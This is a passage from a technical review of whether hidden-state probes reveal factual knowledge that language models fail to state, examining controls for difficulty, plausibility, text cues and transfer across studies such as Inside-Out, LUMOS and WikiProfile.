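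Recalling false facts can also lead a model to the wrong answer. On the entity questions, final answers were correct 71.1% of the time when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained within individual questions. Keeping only reasoning with correct facts raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%. This filtering isn't a fair baseline for a closed-book probe because the fact checker could search the web.

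Models may not use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of models that already reason by default. GPT-OSS-20B's scores rose by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, but the cue did not help with mathematics.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy for most of them. On SimpleQA, GPT-OSS-20B gave many more wrong answers when it reasoned longer, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. This doesn't contradict *Thinking to Recall*, because the result is about making reasoning longer, and Zhao and colleagues note that turning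 it on can still help.

They also argue that reasoning can't add to the information a model already contains about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday. The same limit applies to a probe tested on facts outside its training labels, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning or a probe recovers more of what the model has stored.

A direct comparison would test P(True) and the probe on the same entity questions, both after the same reasoning. *Inside-Out* did not include this test. Xi and colleagues tested probes on reasoning models and found that choosing answers by probe score was no better than a majority vote. P(True) might gain less from reasoning than written answers do, since *LUMOS* reports that step-by-step prompting inflates confidence without improving its calibration.

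### A first letter as a hint

A prompt can also give the model part of the answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to name words from their definitions. They counted a word as a failure only if the greedy answer and all 20 samples were wrong. Drawing another 20 samples recovered 11% of the English words they analysed.

They then supplied the word's first letter. In English, this raised the rate of correct answers by 50 points over the plain retry, while a wrong letter lowered it below the plain retry's rate. For one definition, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word began with "u", it gave the correct answer, "unilateralism", in all 20 samples.

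A first letter also rules out most words, so the model may be searching a shorter list instead of retrieving a word it had stored. Xia and colleagues say their controls can't separate these explanations. They also excluded proper nouns, which make up most answers to entity questions.

The first-letter hint would still be a useful baseline for the answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand. In those cases, the probe scored the complete gold answer, so a model that could write the name after seeing only its first letter would have produced it with far less help than the probe received.

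## Whether the probe reads the fact or something correlated with it

A probe can score well without detecting whether an answer is true. Training favors any information in the hidden states that correlates with correctness, such as how odd the wrong answers sound or how obscure the question is. A better prompt or threshold can't reveal this, because it changes only the model's output. A control has to remove the suspected cue and measure how much of the probe's accuracy remains, or give the cue to a classifier that doesn't use the model's hidden states and measure how much better the probe does.

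### Implausible wrong answers

Azaria and Mitchell's random substitutions produced false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A probe could correctly label many of these as false just by detecting unlikely text.

Servedio and colleagues built a harder set from the same tables. For every true statement, they computed the language model's perplexity on each version with a different value. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. They kept a fact only if its true version was in the tenth with the lowest perplexity, and accepted a false version only if its perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one. False statements in the new set often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a statement's probability would be a poor guide to its truth.

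The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on the original statements, at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B.

| Topic | Original falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods | Statements in the harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7% | 89.4% | 674 |
| Inventions | 88.5% | 78.9% | 336 |
| Elements | 70.1% | 68.0% | 118 |
| Animals | 78.8% | 58.4% | 116 |
| Companies | 86.7% | 77.7% | 326 |
| Mean | 83.2% | 74.5% | |

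Llama's mean accuracy fell by almost 9 points on plausible falsehoods, and OPT-6.7b's fell by 7, from 71.9% to 64.8%. Training on plausible falsehoods too brought Llama's mean back up only to 76.9%, so the new statements are themselves harder. Accuracy fell most on statements about animals, to 58.4%, but 116 statements are too few to tell whether that is above chance.

The Llama probe kept about three quarters of its margin over chance, which is a fairly good result. The test was also easier in one respect, because the filter dropped facts whose true version the model scored as implausible, probably because it had not learned them. The main results don't include an output score for the harder statements, so the gap between probe and output accuracy on them is unknown.

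Implausible text can't fully explain the results on the original set either. The same kind of classifier labelled only 54% of the original statements correctly when trained on the hidden states of BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

### Answers the model wrote itself

Probes did much worse in Servedio and colleagues' other test. They had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and used GPT-4o mini to label the answers. The questions came from 14 quiz websites. Probes trained on answers from 13 of the sites and tested on the remaining one averaged at best 59.4% accuracy for Llama and 58.3% for OPT, where guessing gives 50%. Tuning the cut-off brought no real improvement.

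Because the test keeps only questions that the model answers correctly about half the time, a probe gains nothing by detecting which questions are hard. If the probe's scores follow the two bell curves used earlier for thresholds, 59.4% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. Xi and colleagues' probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.65 over four datasets, so low accuracy is roughly what one would expect here.

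Servedio and colleagues also probed the last token rather than the tokens stating the answer, which may have lowered the score further. Both language models are several years old. The 59% score is good evidence against applying this probe to generated answers, but weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain.

### How hard the question is for any model

Most language models fail on questions about the same obscure people and minor novels. A probe that detects obscurity can therefore predict whether a model will answer correctly without using anything specific to that model.

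In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes on different models' hidden states to predict whether Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly. One probe used Gemma's own hidden states, and the others used those of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a model built to represent text for search. All the probes used hidden states from the last token of the question, before any answer. The factual questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka, without supporting documents, and the mathematics problems came from MATH and GSM1K.

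For factual questions, the table gives the AUROC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states. These differences are averaged over layers, and the table adds Qwen3-32B as a fourth model. The "Split" columns cover only the questions that just one of the two models answered correctly.

| Model predicted | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, split | TriviaQA, split | HotpotQA, split |
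|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 |

On the full test sets, Gemma was the only model whose own hidden states predicted its correctness better than other models' hidden states did. Its hidden states were also usually the best predictors of the other models' correctness, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

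Ashuach and colleagues argue that agreement between models hides any private information a model has about its own correctness. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Llama's hidden states indicate that it can answer a question, Gemma usually can too. On split questions, where only one model is right, predicting one model's correctness from the other's always gives the wrong result. They trained the probes on all kinds of question and tested them only on split ones, because a probe trained on split questions could learn to invert the other model's signal.

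With this filter, a model's own states had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA for all four models. The advantage reached 0.081 at the best layer for Gemma on TriviaQA. It was near zero in the early layers and grew starting around layer 10 to 15, which would fit a signal that depends on recalling the fact. On split MATH problems, the model's own states gave no advantage, with a difference between −0.011 and −0.004.

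These advantages are small, and the absolute scores are lower than one might guess. Ashuach and colleagues also express each difference as a share of the distance between the other model's AUROC and 1. For Gemma on split TriviaQA questions, 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the other model's AUROC must be

$$1 - \frac{0.034}{0.068} = 0.50$$

and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same sum for Llama gives about 0.49 and 0.50. Layer-averaged probes could therefore barely predict which of two disagreeing models was right, even from the model's own states.

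The test itself may also account for part of the advantage, because it penalises the other model's probe for using a signal that normally works. The same penalty applies in mathematics, where no advantage appeared, so the penalty is unlikely to explain all of it.

Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, introduced by "This text discusses". Probes on these stripped texts kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Much of what a question-only probe detects therefore seems to be how familiar the entities are.

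### Models that pass a question-text baseline

A simpler control gives a classifier the text of the question but no hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with four such classifiers, using word counts, length, subject area and expected difficulty. On a new set of 784 questions, Qwen3-1.7B's probe predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than the best of these classifiers, and among obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse.

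On balanced samples from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Llama-3.2-3B's probe beat the text classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B's. On TriviaQA, Llama's lead was more than 20 points. The larger Qwen3-4B's margin was within 2 points of Qwen3-1.7B's, so size doesn't explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. Kazei suggests the cause is Llama's later training, in which Meta taught Llama 3 models to decline questions that they tended to answer wrongly.

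The Llama figures come from a single run in which Qwen judged the answers. Taking the best of 29 layers inflates every margin slightly, but far too little to matter for a lead above 20 points. Question difficulty may explain nearly all of a probe's success in one model and only part of it in another.

### Comparing answers to the same question

None of these question-only probes could choose between two candidate answers, so the difficulty objection applies most directly to AUROC over a whole dataset. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a part that depends only on the question and a part that also depends on the answer:

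$$s(q, a) = d(q) + c(q, a)$$

For a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to the same question,

$$s(q, a) - s(q, \tilde{a}) = c(q, a) - c(q, \tilde{a})$$

The difficulty term $d(q)$ cancels, however large it is, so it can't affect K or the choice among sampled answers.

Gekhman and colleagues' training pairs also reduce the problem. The correct and wrong answers in a pair share $d(q)$, so training does little to make the probe rely on it. This is the best defense of *Inside-Out* against the argument in *Masked by Consensus*.

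The term $c(q, a)$ could still reflect how well a name fits the question in general, without any memory of the particular fact. Swapping in another model's hidden states would not settle this, because Llama might have learned the same facts and rank Gemma's candidates well for that reason. A better test would use facts that one model can recall and the other can't, as the split questions do.

In a logic task, Kirin found that a probe on the first 48 tokens of a written solution could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions even when both were for the same problem. But the probe's signal tracked when a solution stated its final answer, and the correct solution stated it later than the incorrect one in 78% of the 237 pairs.

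### What the visible text gives away

Villuri and colleagues labelled written logic conclusions by keyword overlap. On data unlike the training set, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.856, while ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached 0.870.

They then had two strong language models judge the answers more carefully. Under the strict version of these labels, the features scored 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model and the probe scored 0.818. Adding the hidden states to the features did not improve the result. This is because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which a reader can spot without knowing any logic.

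Testing on new data doesn't expose the false signal from keyword labels, because the new labels also depend on the answer's wording. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same pattern in question answering more generally, where labels based on word overlap make error detectors look better than they are, and answer length alone can match complex detectors.

Another way to test what a probe gets from the answer alone is to hide the question. In their yes–no version of the logic task, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and probed only the conclusion. The AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal did not depend on the premises. False conclusions made by adding a negation were easy to detect without premises (0.933). For those made by swapping the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, which shows that the probe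 did use the premises, most clearly when the wording gave little help.

Some benchmarks leak the answer more directly. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 error detectors, in some cases on prompts that contained both the correct and the false answer. On one such dataset, HaluEval, their probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.96, but this fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. On HaluBench, which has no reference answer in the prompt, a simplified version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.91, against 0.60 for P(True). It also beat both values the paper gives for its text-only baseline, 0.77 and about 0.50.

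Answers to closed-book questions are usually just names, so they can contain fewer wording cues that a probe could use instead of the fact. The word-based classifiers in *Inside-Out* performed at chance on new questions, which rules out simple word cues in that study.

### How much hidden states add to everything else

A probe can perform worse than a text baseline and still contain information that the baseline lacks. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this by adding hidden states to a strong baseline that combined the answer, its surface form, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between samples.

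Both tasks concerned cybersecurity. In the recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and wrote its catalogue identifier. An identifier that did not exist counted as an error. The other task was multiple choice. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors, and the last column is the gain divided by the baseline's distance from a perfect score.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining distance |
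|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |

Hidden states alone look most impressive on the recall task, but they add the least there. This is partly because the label, whether an identifier exists, is a property of the identifier itself. A classifier that used only the identifier scored 0.983 for Qwen, helped by identifiers that appeared in both the training and the test data.

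The gain from adding hidden states depends considerably on what the baseline covers, so a large gain can simply mean a weak baseline. Llama often explained its choice of option, and when Li, Ma and Wang included that explanation in the baseline, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039, or 17% of the remaining distance. When they removed the signals from generation, hidden states appeared to add more, but the combined detector became worse.

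The gain is 14% to 17% of the remaining distance in all four cases once the baseline includes Llama's explanations. That similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the gain on the recall task is tiny mostly because there was little room left to improve.

Results on other tasks are similar. In Kirin's logic task, output probabilities and six features of the question together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states did so with 0.683. Combining the two methods scored about 0.05 higher than either alone, so methods with equal scores don't necessarily use the same information.

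Asking a model to rate its confidence in its own answer can be a strong baseline on factual questions. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted whether models had answered TriviaQA questions correctly. For Llama-3-8B, predictions from hidden states were 75.9% accurate, compared with 78.9% for the model's own rating and 69.9% for always predicting "correct". For Qwen2.5-7B, hidden states were more accurate than the rating, at 78.2% compared with 72.7%.

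### Transfer between tasks

A probe that detects truth should work on questions unlike its training data. Orgad and colleagues used ten datasets covering trivia, arithmetic, pronouns, film reviews and inference between sentences. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which at first seems to support a general truth signal.

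Orgad and colleagues scored their probes generously. If a probe ranked answers the wrong way round on a new dataset, they reversed the ranking, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5. They also chose the token and layer that worked best on the test dataset.

Orgad and colleagues then subtracted from the probe's AUROC the AUROC of a score that needs no probe, the lowest logit among the tokens stating the answer. Most of the apparent transfer disappeared, and the probe rarely did better than this output score on a new kind of task. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness.

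In the exceptions, probes outperformed the output score when transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, all of which require recalling facts. They also transferred among several common-sense tasks. With this control, the evidence therefore supports a claim limited to recalled facts better than a claim about truth in general.

Subtracting two AUROCs can't show that a transferred probe detects the same thing as the logits, because the two scores could succeed on different questions, as hidden states and simple features did in Kirin's task. Training a classifier on both scores and testing it on the new dataset would show whether the probe adds anything to the logits.

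Other transfer results vary by model and dataset. Kazei transferred probes between three sets of factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B's probe kept about 81% of its lead over a baseline that always predicts the more common label, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost most of theirs. That baseline ignores the question, so some of the lead Llama's probe kept may come from detecting question difficulty. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a probe scoring 0.80 on HaluBench scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on five other datasets.

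### Controls and results for four main studies

The table combines the original studies with later tests by other researchers. "Passed" means most of the probe's advantage remained, and "by design" means the original set-up already limited the problem.

| Control | Azaria and Mitchell | Li, Patel and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues | Gekhman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong answers | Passed on statements, with a drop of 9 points; weak on generated answers | By design: popular misconceptions | By design: the model's own errors | By design: the model's own errors |
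| Question difficulty held fixed | Largely by design: true and false versions of facts | Largely by design: true and false answers to each question | Mixed: −3 to +4 points against a majority vote on TriviaQA | Passed |
| Another model's hidden states | Passed against BERT | No known result | Not in the main results | No known result |
| Text-only classifier | No known result | Partly passed: six style features reach 69%, the best probe 83% | Not in the main results | Passed for word cues |
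| Reliable labels | By design: mostly facts from tables | Mostly passed: a checker disputed 7% | Uncertain: mostly string matching | Mostly passed: 91% to 100% of accepted answers correct |
| Transfer to other kinds of question | Passed across topics | Failed in a similar model | Failed across most tasks, passed among factual datasets | No known result |

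## Which facts show the largest gaps

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested four kinds of fact, or relations: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Their probe did better on all four. The gap differed widely between models and may also differ between relations, but they did not test for that. Each model had only 400 to 450 questions per relation, so relations with similar gaps could rank in a different order in a new sample, and the study does not support a firm ranking.

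Llama's relative gaps for the four relations are all positive and average 14%, which limits how much they can differ. The largest can be at most about 56%, roughly Gemma's average over the same relations.

Differences in wording and labelling would also make any ranking less reliable. Exact matching found 35% to 40% of the correct answers about authors and record labels but only about 20% of those about spouses and manufacturers, which suggests that the names of spouses and manufacturers come in more forms. K counts every form, so for these questions a score has more correct answers to place above the wrong ones. The answers the judge accepted were also wrong most often for manufacturers, which probably hides more of the gap there.

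All four relations have names as answers, and those names are hard to guess, so the relations cover a narrow range of facts. How often a fact appeared in a model's training data probably varies much more.

### Facts that a model has only partly learned

Outsiders can rarely count how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 25 facts in each of six categories, including politics, medicine and religion. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, using ten training sentences per fact. The training text contained only statements, not the open questions or yes–no checks used as tests.

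All eight models learned to verify facts before they could write them. The gap between the two abilities usually shrank as both improved, and it shrank faster in the larger models. Phi-4 Mini, the 3.8-billion-parameter model, kept a gap throughout. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not reflect these changes, since it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

Training on other facts can reopen the gap. Davidson and colleagues stopped training models on the invented facts at four different points and continued with unrelated real facts. Written answers about the invented facts quickly became much less accurate, while yes–no accuracy fell more slowly and levelled off higher. Yes–no accuracy stayed highest in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. A model that can't write a fact correctly may therefore still pass a yes–no check on it if it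 once learned the fact, but will pass only by luck if it never did.

Facts that change cause another kind of error. When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, the models switched to the new answer and almost never wrote the old one. But they accepted both answers in yes–no checks, perhaps because none of the new sentences denied the old answer.

A model can accept both answers and still rank them correctly, though, for example by giving the new answer a P(True) of 0.98 and the old one 0.80. The result therefore predicts yes–no errors on updated facts, but it doesn't show whether a probe would rank the two answers better than P(True) does.

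Real facts rarely appear in training data as ten short sentences that all state the same thing, and models learn most of them during their main training run, not fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues suspect the gaps would be larger under these natural conditions, but they didn't test this directly.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, using real facts from 2002 to 2024. They asked for closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, final scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They assumed that people write most about stock prices and least about lottery numbers, and more about recent years than early ones. For each fact, the models answered one open question and two yes-no questions, one with the true value and one with an altered value.

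The results fell into three regimes. With very little coverage, the models could neither write nor verify the facts. With more coverage, they could verify the facts but not write them, and with enough, they could do both. Recent events tended to reach the last regime, and stock prices reached it for earlier years than basketball scores did. Lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

The three datasets differ in the form of their answers as well as in coverage. A lottery draw has several numbers to get right, a basketball score has two and a closing price is a single figure, so open questions about the lottery would be harder even with equal coverage. The trend over time within each dataset is better evidence about the effect of coverage, because the form of the answer stays the same.

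For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 wrote the correct score 50% of the time at a low reasoning setting. In yes–no checks, it accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected the altered one 88% of the time, for an average accuracy of 84%. Guessing helps only on the yes–no checks, so the 34-point difference overstates the gap. With the same coin-flip correction as before, 84% corresponds to recognising 68% of the scores, which makes the gap 18 points.

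The gap was wider in smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. These models rarely wrote a correct answer that the larger model missed. In yes–no checks, they were better at accepting true statements than at rejecting false ones, so a bias towards "yes" accounts for some of their apparent knowledge. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, also declined most open questions about the less-covered topics but didn't decline the yes–no checks. Some of its failures on open questions were therefore refusals, although it was seldom right when it did answer.

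Davidson and colleagues also tested real facts that change every week, the positions of songs on the Billboard Hot 100 chart. They paired a week and a position with a wrong song, either a random one from the top ten or one that held that position in a nearby week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected the nearby song less often than the random one, especially when it was only one week off. This resembles the result for invented facts with two accepted answers, but confusion about dates could also cause it. If superseded answers were the main cause, the models might be expected to accept songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later ones. GPT 5.4 did, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted both about equally often.

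### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues tested encoding and recall with the WikiProfile benchmark. For each fact, it has two questions that supply the Wikipedia passage, four that don't, and four multiple-choice questions. Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

Calderon and colleagues used page views to separate rare facts from popular ones and see which encoded facts the models fail to recall. The table compares the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths for Gemini-3-Pro. The last row is the product of the other two.

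| Gemini-3-Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled without reasoning, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| Encoded and recalled | 59.8% | 84.2% | 24.4 points |

If the model encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the last difference would shrink by only about 3 points, so nearly all of the disadvantage of rare facts appears at recall. But the passage may make rare facts look encoded more often than they are, because it can help a model work out an answer it hasn't stored. Popular facts are already too close to 100% for this to raise their rate much.

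The 21-point difference also depends on a strict rule, under which a model must pass all four questions to count as recalling a fact. If it passed each one independently, 63.3% would correspond to

$$0.633^{1/4} \approx 0.89$$

per question and 84.6% to about 0.96, a difference of only 7 points. The four questions are certainly not independent, since they concern the same fact, so the typical difference on a single question probably lies between 7 and 21 points.

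Reversed questions ask for the entity that comes first in the Wikipedia text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could pick out many answers that they failed to write, although the wrong options differ between the two directions and may have been easier to rule out for reversed questions.

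The direction of a question mattered far more than its wording. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to the source text and more natural versions, and found no significant difference. This slightly weakens the concern about *Inside-Out* using a single phrasing, but a model with equal averages on both versions can still fail one version of a particular question.

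Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, the gain was 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which left the two directions only about 2 points apart. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they didn't encode. The models also gave correct answers more consistently, so the gain doesn't come just from trying a wider variety of answers.

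This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that more reasoning barely improved written answers about prices, scores and lottery numbers. This may be because WikiProfile compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues mainly varied the amount. Related facts may also help a model recall the name of a band's first venue but not a closing price. Neither study tests these explanations.

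Larger models don't necessarily recall a greater share of what they encode. The share of facts that Gemma 3 doesn't encode fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, while the share it encodes but can't recall rose to as much as 40% without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling improves storage more than access. A model that encodes very few facts can't have a large gap between what it encodes and what it recalls.

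Both studies compare different kinds of output, and neither uses a probe. Their results suggest that a probe should beat generated answers most clearly on rare, reversed and partly forgotten facts. They don't show that it would beat P(True) or a multiple-choice answer, because those methods also use the model's ability to recognise a correct answer. Outside researchers can't probe GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 because they don't have access to the hidden states, but they could add probes to WikiProfile's tests of Gemma 3, whose weights are public.

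### Rare facts with a probe

*LUMOS* comes closest to a direct test. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so the researchers could search that data for the entities in their questions. They compared common entities with ones that appeared exactly once. The search matched exact names, so it could miss mentions of an entity under another name.

The abstract reports that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts "with high separability (84%)" but expresses them only 54% of the time. These figures can't be subtracted, because the 84% is the average score a probe gave to correct answers and the 54% is the model's accuracy on four-option questions. A probe that gave every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would also get 84%.

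A fairer comparison uses another probe from the same study, based on Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. It scores each of the four options separately and picks the one with the highest score, so random guessing would get 25% under both methods. The web questions are about entities in web pages and Wikipedia, and the academic questions draw on research papers. The last row is for questions about events after the models' release, built from Wikipedia's coverage of current events.

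| Questions | 7B answers | Probe's lead | 13B answers | Probe's lead | 32B answers | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, common entities | 86.5% | +4.2 | 87.7% | +3.6 | 92.2% | +0.8 |
| Web, rare entities | 53.6% | +22.1 | 60.9% | +16.5 | 68.2% | +11.1 |
| Academic | 75.5% | +0.2 | 79.8% | +3.2 | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Later events | 47.5% | +19.6 | 52.6% | +22.3 | 60.5% | +14.4 |

The first two rows seem at first to confirm the prediction for rare facts. The probe's lead is much wider on rare entities at every model size, and it narrows as the models grow. Common entities leave less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because in the 7B model the probe's lead equals 32% of the model's error rate on common entities and 48% on rare ones.

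Difficulty alone doesn't produce a gap. The 7B model gets a quarter of the academic questions wrong, yet on these questions the probe is barely more accurate than the model. The model's accuracy is only 5 points lower on the web questions as a whole, but there the probe is 13 points more accurate than the model.

The way *LUMOS* measures the model's accuracy also widens the lead. It averages over eleven answers to each question, ten of them random samples, while the probe makes one fixed choice. Let $C$ be the average share of answers that go to the model's most frequent option, and $V$ the share of questions on which that option is correct. If the model is equally consistent when right and wrong, and its other answers spread evenly over the remaining three options, its average accuracy is

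$$A = VC + (1-V)\,\frac{1-C}{3}$$

On rare entities, $C$ is 74% in the 7B model, 76% in the 13B and 82% in the 32B. Solving for $V$ gives about 69%, 78% and 81%, while the probe scores 76%, 77% and 79%. By this estimate, choosing the most frequent option would cut the probe's lead to 7 points in the 7B model and remove it in the other two. Models are usually more consistent when they are right. Accounting for this would lower the estimates of $V$, so the probe may keep somewhat more of its lead.

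Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the 7B model's accuracy on rare entities to 63.3% and reduced the probe's lead from 22 points to 12, but it made almost no difference to the 32B model. Step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered the accuracy of both models, whereas it produced large gains on WikiProfile. OLMo 2 isn't designed to reason at length, and listing four options already makes recall much easier.

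OLMo 2's yes–no judgements don't fit the earlier pattern well either. The 7B model answered 86.5% of the questions about common entities correctly, but it was right only 25.4% of the time when judging whether a proposed answer was correct. *LUMOS* attributes similar results on other questions to overconfidence, but these scores look more like those of a model that rejects nearly every proposed answer. If the proposed answers were the model's own, rejecting all of them would score 13.5% on common entities and 46.4% on rare ones. The measured score on rare entities was 43.2%.

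The 32B model appears to lean toward accepting answers instead. It judged 92.3% of answers about common entities correctly and 67.0% of those about rare entities, while accepting every answer would score 92.2% and 68.2%. A misplaced threshold can therefore make yes–no judgements look much worse on rare facts than on common ones, or the reverse. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of correct and incorrect answers.

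The later events in the table are a bigger problem for the idea that rare facts are hidden. OLMo 2 can't have learned the outcomes of events that happened after its training, but the probe's lead on these questions is about as wide as on rare entities in the 7B model and wider in the other two. Some of these questions may be answerable from older knowledge, so the researchers dropped every question that any of the three models had answered correctly in open form, even once in eleven attempts. The probe still led by 20, 12 and 16 points. On RealTime QA, a collection of news questions, the probe had no lead in the 7B model after the same filter and trailed in the other two.

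On the Wikipedia questions, at least, the probe must be using something other than a memory of the event. It may have learned from its training labels how correct options tend to differ from wrong ones, for example in length or detail. These cues could help with rare entities, where the model's own answers are weak, and add little on common ones, where the model is already right. OLMo 2's public training data would allow a stricter test, comparing matched questions about entities that appeared once with questions about entities that never appeared. If the probe's lead over the generated answers were wider for entities that appeared once, that would be much better evidence that the probe is reading stored facts.
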